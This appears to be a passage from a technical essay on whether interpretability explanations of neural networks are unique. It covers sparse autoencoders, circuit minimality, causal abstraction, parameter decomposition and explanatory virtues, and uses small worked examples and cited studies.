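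The result depends on linear mixing. If any transformation is allowed, one can replace $x_1$ with its percentile, and $x_2$ with its percentile among cases with the same $x_1$. This gives two independent signals whatever the sources were, and starting with $x_2$ usually gives a different pair. Independence is also hard to defend for the concepts in a language model, since topic and sentiment often vary together in real text.

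Sparse coding is the problem that sparse autoencoders try to solve. A dictionary $D$ lists directions, and each activation vector is $x = Dz$, where the code $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. Take the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (1, 1)$, and allow two at a time. The vector $(2, 1)$ then has three codes:

$$2d_1 + d_2 = d_1 + d_3 = 2d_3 - d_2.$$

If the dictionary is known, the code is unique whenever every $2k$ columns are linearly independent, that is, none of them is a linear combination of the others. Suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, give the same vector. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so it must be zero because the columns are independent. Any three vectors in a plane are dependent, so the example meets the condition for codes with one active direction but not for codes with two.

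According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), the data determine an unknown dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions, if the codes are also diverse enough. Diversity is needed because, for example, if two directions are only ever active together, any other two directions in the same plane would fit the data just as well.

A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. One machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s counts the 1s modulo 4 and accepts if the count is 0 or 2. States 0 and 2 can merge because no continuation of the string is accepted from one and rejected from the other. States 1 and 3 can merge for the same reason, which leaves a machine with two states, even and odd. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem,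 merging states this way always leads to the same smallest machine, apart from the names of its states. Without determinism, there can be several different smallest machines.

This uniqueness concerns the strings a machine accepts. A network that internally counted modulo 4 would have the same smallest machine, but that machine would misdescribe how the network works. Swapping the network's internal states 0 and 2 would never change its output, so one would have to read the activations to notice the swap. A finite set of test strings also cannot identify the smallest machine unless someone knows a limit on its number of states.

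### The smallest circuit

Choosing the smallest circuit looks like choosing the smallest automaton, but circuits have no counterpart to merging states. The two algorithms from the XOR network in the last section show the difficulty. Written as formulas, they are:

- ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and not ($x_1$ and $x_2$)
- ($x_1$ and not $x_2$) or ($x_2$ and not $x_1$)

If only "and" and "or" count as operations, the two formulas tie at three each. If "not" also counts, the first formula has fewer, with four operations to the second's five. The preference between them therefore depends on a counting convention that has nothing to do with the network.

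In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Relabelling, the possibility raised in the last section, can't explain this lack of uniqueness, because the search ignored interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether anyone should dismiss an explanation because it has one more node than an entirely different one.

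A more careful version of minimality looks at what happens when parts of the circuit are missing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two conditions that researchers add to the requirement that a circuit $C$ reproduce the behaviour of the model $M$. With $F$ as a measure of performance, completeness requires

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every set $K$ of parts removed from both. Minimality requires that, for every part of the circuit, there be some set of other removals after which removing that part matters.

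In the two-node network from the first section, where $A$ and $B$ each copy the input, only one circuit meets these conditions. The circuit containing only $A$ is incomplete because removing $A$ leaves it with no nodes, while the full network still has $B$. The circuit containing only $B$ is incomplete for the same reason. The circuit with both nodes is complete, and it is minimal because each node affects the output once the other is removed.

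If we set removed units to 0, the conditions also leave only one circuit in the XOR network, the one without $R$, since $R$ makes no difference to the output whichever other units we remove. But on the input $(1, 1)$ this circuit gets both of its second-layer units wrong, with $U = 0$ and $V = 1$ where the network has $U = 1$ and $V = 0$.

Completeness cannot be fully verified on a real network. One circuit that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 has 1,158 connections, and therefore $2^{1158}$ subsets. Researchers can test a sample of removals, and a single bad failure is enough to reject a circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that sometimes no circuit satisfies all the conditions, because they conflict, and that search algorithms usually find only approximately optimal circuits.

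### Accounting for every state

Méloux and colleagues suggest returning to full causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a version called constructive abstraction, which divides the network's units into groups and assigns each group to a variable of the explanatory algorithm. Interventions on the groups must correspond systematically to interventions on the variables.

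This excludes the circuit without $R$ as an account of the second layer, because that circuit predicts the wrong values for $U$ and $V$. It doesn't exclude either of the two algorithms. The explanation in terms of $P$ and $Q$ can group $R$ with $P$ and ignore its value, because $R$ never affects the output once $P$ and $Q$ are fixed. It can also treat $U$ and $V$ as part of the step that produces the output. Likewise, the explanation in terms of $U$ and $V$ can treat $P$, $Q$ and $R$ as part of the input.

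Full causal abstraction may leave several explanations, but they don't conflict. If two explanations correctly predict every intervention on their groups, they must agree about the result of any experiment that both describe. This agreement is most of what people wanted from uniqueness.

The guarantee holds only for an exact match, which nobody can establish for a large network because activations vary continuously and researchers can test only a sample of swaps. Two explanations can each reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 95% and still conflict on the remaining cases, or on combinations of activations that the swaps never produce. Dividing units into separate groups is also a problem, because a neuron in a language model can help represent several variables.

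### Linear maps

Alignment maps can handle variables that share neurons, and requiring the maps to be linear excludes the lookup tables that let any algorithm fit. Both algorithms for the XOR network still meet this condition, because each of their variables is a single unit, and reading off one unit is about the simplest linear map there is.

One would also like a reason to expect linear variables. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give one for networks that learn to classify. They suppose that hidden variables $z$ determine the probability of each label $y$ through

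$$p(y \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^* z),$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The network computes activations $h(z)$ and applies a linear readout $U$ to get its own scores. If it gets every probability right, its scores must equal the true ones, up to a shared constant that softmax ignores. Hence $U h(z) = W^* z$, and the part of $h$ that the readout uses is linear in $z$.

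The network can achieve this only if its activations have at least as many dimensions as the rank of $W^*$, the number of independent combinations of hidden variables that affect the labels. Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer dimensions, the best activations are generally non-linear. In simulations with a rank of 8, non-linear encoders performed better than linear ones at 2, 4 and 6 dimensions, and both were almost perfect at 8 and 10.

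The theorem does not determine the individual variables. If there are two labels and their log-odds are $z_1 + z_2$, the network needs to represent only the sum, and nobody can recover $z_1$ from that. The theorem also does not cover parts of the activations that the readout ignores, which may be non-linear. Nobody can check its main assumption on a language model, because the true hidden variables are unknown. GPT-2's smallest version may well have too few dimensions, with 768 to predict about 50,000 possible tokens.

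Zhou and Klindt obtain single variables by adding conditions on the neurons. Activations must be non-negative, with a fixed variance and as little energy (average squared activation) as possible, and there must be exactly as many neurons as hidden variables. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, so each has variance 1:

| Neuron | Variance | Mean | Energy |
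|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | $\sqrt{2}$ | 3 |
| $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron that adds the variables uses more energy than one that represents $z_1$ alone. The neuron that subtracts them uses less, but its activation can be negative. Requiring low energy and non-negative activations therefore leaves only neurons that each represent one variable, up to order and scale. In simulations, non-negative neurons trained on sparse, non-negative data reached this result, but only after long training. One can measure the energy and sign of real activations, but cannot determine whether the number of neurons matches the number of hidden variables.

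### Identifying the features of a sparse autoencoder

Most researchers expect a layer to represent more features than it has neurons, so they rely on sparsity to make the explanation unique. Zhou and Klindt prove that an optimally trained classifier preserves the condition for unique sparse codes. If at most $k$ hidden variables are active at once, and every $2k$ columns of the true matrix that compresses them are linearly independent, then every $2k$ columns of the matrix the network learns are also linearly independent. The code is then unique given the learned matrix. Finding that matrix from activations alone also requires the codes to be diverse.

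*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a sparse autoencoder's training objective has a unique solution, apart from the order of the features, under three conditions. Features must be so rare that almost no input contains two, the autoencoder must have exactly as many features as the network has, and any two features must point in directions at least 90 degrees apart. At most $2N$ directions in $N$ dimensions can meet the last condition. A layer with 768 dimensions therefore has room for at most 1,536 features, far fewer than the roughly 32,000 in the lists Paulo and Belrose compared.

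*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) identifies the smallest set of features that could have produced the data, without assuming that the number of features is known. Its conditions limit how many features an input can contain and require at least as many data points as features. It's easy to collect enough data, but we can't count the true features in an input without already knowing what they are.

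In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) avoid assumptions about true features. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if two training runs must give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, apart from order and sign. They prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because one dictionary can allow several codes, as the three directions in the plane illustrate.

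Linear independence is not enough either when reconstruction is imperfect. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are independent, but replacing one with the other changes the reconstruction by a squared distance of only 0.2. On activations of length 1 from Pythia, the squared error of a standard autoencoder was 0.166, so errors of this size are normal. A stricter condition, the restricted isometry property, requires

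$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every sparse code $z$ and some small $\delta$. The two similar directions fail it, because the code $(1, -1)$ has a squared length of 2 and produces a vector with a squared length of 0.2.

Checking every combination is infeasible, because with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, there are about $10^{170}$ sets of 80. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for features that are active on at least one of two randomly drawn inputs. They prove that two autoencoders meeting this weaker condition are nearly identical if both have small errors on almost all inputs and features appear in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. The differences between the autoencoders shrink to zero as the errors do.

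A score that is 0 for perpendicular directions can also estimate how well a trained dictionary meets the condition. On Pythia, the standard autoencoder scored 0.183, and a penalty during training lowered this to 0.114. Random directions would score about $79/768 \approx 0.10$, so there was little room for further improvement. But the theorem depends on the worst case, and the score is only an average. The reconstruction errors, between 0.148 and 0.179, are also too large for the theorem to guarantee close agreement.

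The experiments compared training runs by the overlap between the features active on the same input (1 means identical sets). The synthetic data came from a known dictionary of random directions, and DINOv2 is a vision model:

| Autoencoder | Synthetic data | Pythia | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Allows negative activations | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Also penalises similar directions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
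| Also computes codes in several steps | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The last version recovered nearly the same codes every time on synthetic data, but was less stable than the standard autoencoder on both real models. Nelson and colleagues blame the training process, since this version also had the lowest reconstruction error on both. Alternatively, real activations may not be sparse sums from one fixed dictionary, in which case better training wouldn't help.

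### The shortest description

$2d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + d_3$ are equally simple if simplicity is measured by the number of active features, since both use two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish this measure, which counts entities, from the number of bits needed to state an explanation. They report that switching autoencoders to the second measure made feature-based explanations unique.

In an efficient code, naming a feature that is active on a share $p$ of inputs takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. If $d_2$ is active on a quarter of inputs and $d_3$ on a sixteenth, naming $d_2$ takes 2 bits and naming $d_3$ takes 4. The first description is then shorter, unless the bits needed to state each feature's strength reverse the order. If the two features were equally common and their strengths took the same number of bits to state, the descriptions would still tie. Description length makes ties less common,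 and researchers can compute it on a real model, but only after choosing how to encode features and strengths.

A third measure, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, seems to avoid that choice. But no algorithm can compute this length in general, and it also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length by a bounded amount, which may still be larger than the difference between two candidate explanations.

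In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for the shortest description of a network's weights. They treat all the weights as one long vector and split it into components that add up to the original. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, involving few layers and few directions within a layer. A description of every neuron would be accurate but much longer than necessary.

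Suppose one layer copies two numbers, so its weight matrix is the identity. With $e_1 = (1, 0)$, $e_2 = (0, 1)$, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, there are at least two ways to split the matrix:

$$I = e_1 e_1^T + e_2 e_2^T = u u^T + w w^T.$$

All four components are equally simple. If each input has only one nonzero number, the split along $e_1$ and $e_2$ needs one component per input and the split along $u$ and $w$ needs two, so the first gives a shorter explanation. If each input instead lies along $u$ or $w$, the second split gives the shorter one. If both numbers are always nonzero and follow independent Gaussian distributions, neither split is shorter. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the preferred mechanism depends on the data as well as the network.

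The method uses the gradients of the output to estimate how much each component matters for a given input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and adjusts them until the output matches the full network's. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with a small error. They list robustness to the method's settings among the things that still need work.

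Later versions test more strictly whether components that seem unused really are. If two components cancel each other, removing both can make them look unnecessary, even though removing either one alone ruins the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore removes random combinations, wholly or partly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, search for the combinations that do the most damage, and train the components to withstand them. They applied this to a language model with 67 million weights and used the result to edit how it predicts emotions.

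Anyone can verify that the components add up to the original weights. An adversarial search can show that a decomposition is wrong, but finding no error doesn't prove it right, since nobody can try every partial removal. Bushnaq and colleagues call components with all the required properties strong candidates for the true mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

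### Explanatory virtues

Description length is only one of the qualities philosophers have proposed for choosing between theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list about a dozen and call them explanatory virtues because they consider them signs of truth. They give the most weight to whether an explanation is simple, is hard to vary, and succeeds on data that were unavailable when it was formed.

An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit improves

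$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. This excludes explanations with adjustable parts that could accommodate any result. But it requires only a local maximum, and there may be many. With only "and", "or" and "not" available, changing a single operation or input in either XOR formula gives a wrong answer somewhere, so both formulas are hard to vary.

Co-explanation, the ability to explain several observations together, could distinguish between explanations that do equally well on a single task. Suppose removing a component disrupts each of two tasks with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The probability that both are disrupted is $\tfrac{1}{4}$ if the tasks use separate mechanisms and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ if they share one, so seeing both disruptions favours the shared mechanism by one bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi complain that researchers usually study circuits one task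 at a time and so miss this evidence.

The virtues can also conflict. One explanation may be more accurate and another simpler, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't give a fixed rule for weighing one virtue against another. They refer instead to explanations that make the best available trade-offs, and there is normally more than one of these. Different measures of simplicity may also rank the same explanations differently.

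They find compact proofs promising because such proofs make two of the virtues checkable. A researcher uses the explanation to write a program that proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy, then records how tight the bound is and how much computation the proof takes. If a model reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, a proof that runs the model on every input needs about 16.8 million runs. An explanation that reduces the argument to pairs of tokens might need only $64^2 = 4{,}096$ checks, though the bound would be somewhat looser. A false explanation will usually give a poor bound, but two good explanations could give equally good bounds. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

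### Claiming only what the interventions can distinguish

Researchers can also narrow the claim without adding evidence. Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state, for every interpretability claim, the exact quantity it concerns, the interventions that bear on it, and the hypotheses those interventions can't distinguish. Uniqueness then means that all these hypotheses give the same value for that quantity, even if they differ in other ways.

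They use a chatbot's refusals as an example. If activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses a request, the two are correlated. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusals under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer contains the only refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model might have the same effect. Saying what would have happened on a particular prompt also requires specifying what stays fixed.

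In the XOR network, a narrower question can have a unique answer. Swapping activations in the first layer never distinguishes the full network from the circuit without $R$. A researcher who has made only those swaps can still say exactly how the output depends on $P$ and $Q$, because that dependence is the same in both candidates. They need to intervene on $V$ to find out whether it matters.

How unique an explanation must be depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require identifying only the group of dimensions that carries a concept, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying individual elements. A rotation within the group would not harm steering but would spoil the edit.

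Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The researchers gave verbs such as "encodes" a causal meaning, but some authors may use them more loosely, so this result doesn't mean that half the findings were wrong.

Researchers can check most of this on a real network, since they know which interventions they made. Establishing the full set of indistinguishable hypotheses is harder. Finding a new rival shows that the set was larger than previously thought, but failing to find one doesn't show that the set is complete. Proving completeness requires a theorem, with assumptions like those for sparse codes.

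### Training models that allow fewer explanations

These conditions apply to a network that already exists. Developers could instead train networks that have fewer explanations. Encouraging sparsity does not reliably lead to a single circuit, as the last section described. Training Méloux and colleagues' small networks on more functions at once did lower the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

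Madsen and colleagues built the terms of the explanation into a language model with 8 billion weights. They labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts, and trained the model to pass information through a layer of concepts just before its output. The model scores each possible token by adding up contributions from known concepts, an unlabelled part and a remainder.

This removes one source of ambiguity that affects sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder infers afterwards which features make up an activation vector, and several answers may fit. Here the model computes the concept activations itself and uses them to produce the output, so anyone with access to the model can read them and check that their contributions add up. Training also gives the model a token that means "no information here", which is a natural baseline for input attributions.

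The sum explains only the last step. The layers that compute the concept activations are still an ordinary network, which may allow as many explanations as any other. The sum also doesn't show whether a concept's label correctly describes what activates it, and people or other models must examine examples to test that. The model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the method seems practical for new models, but it can't explain a model already trained without it.
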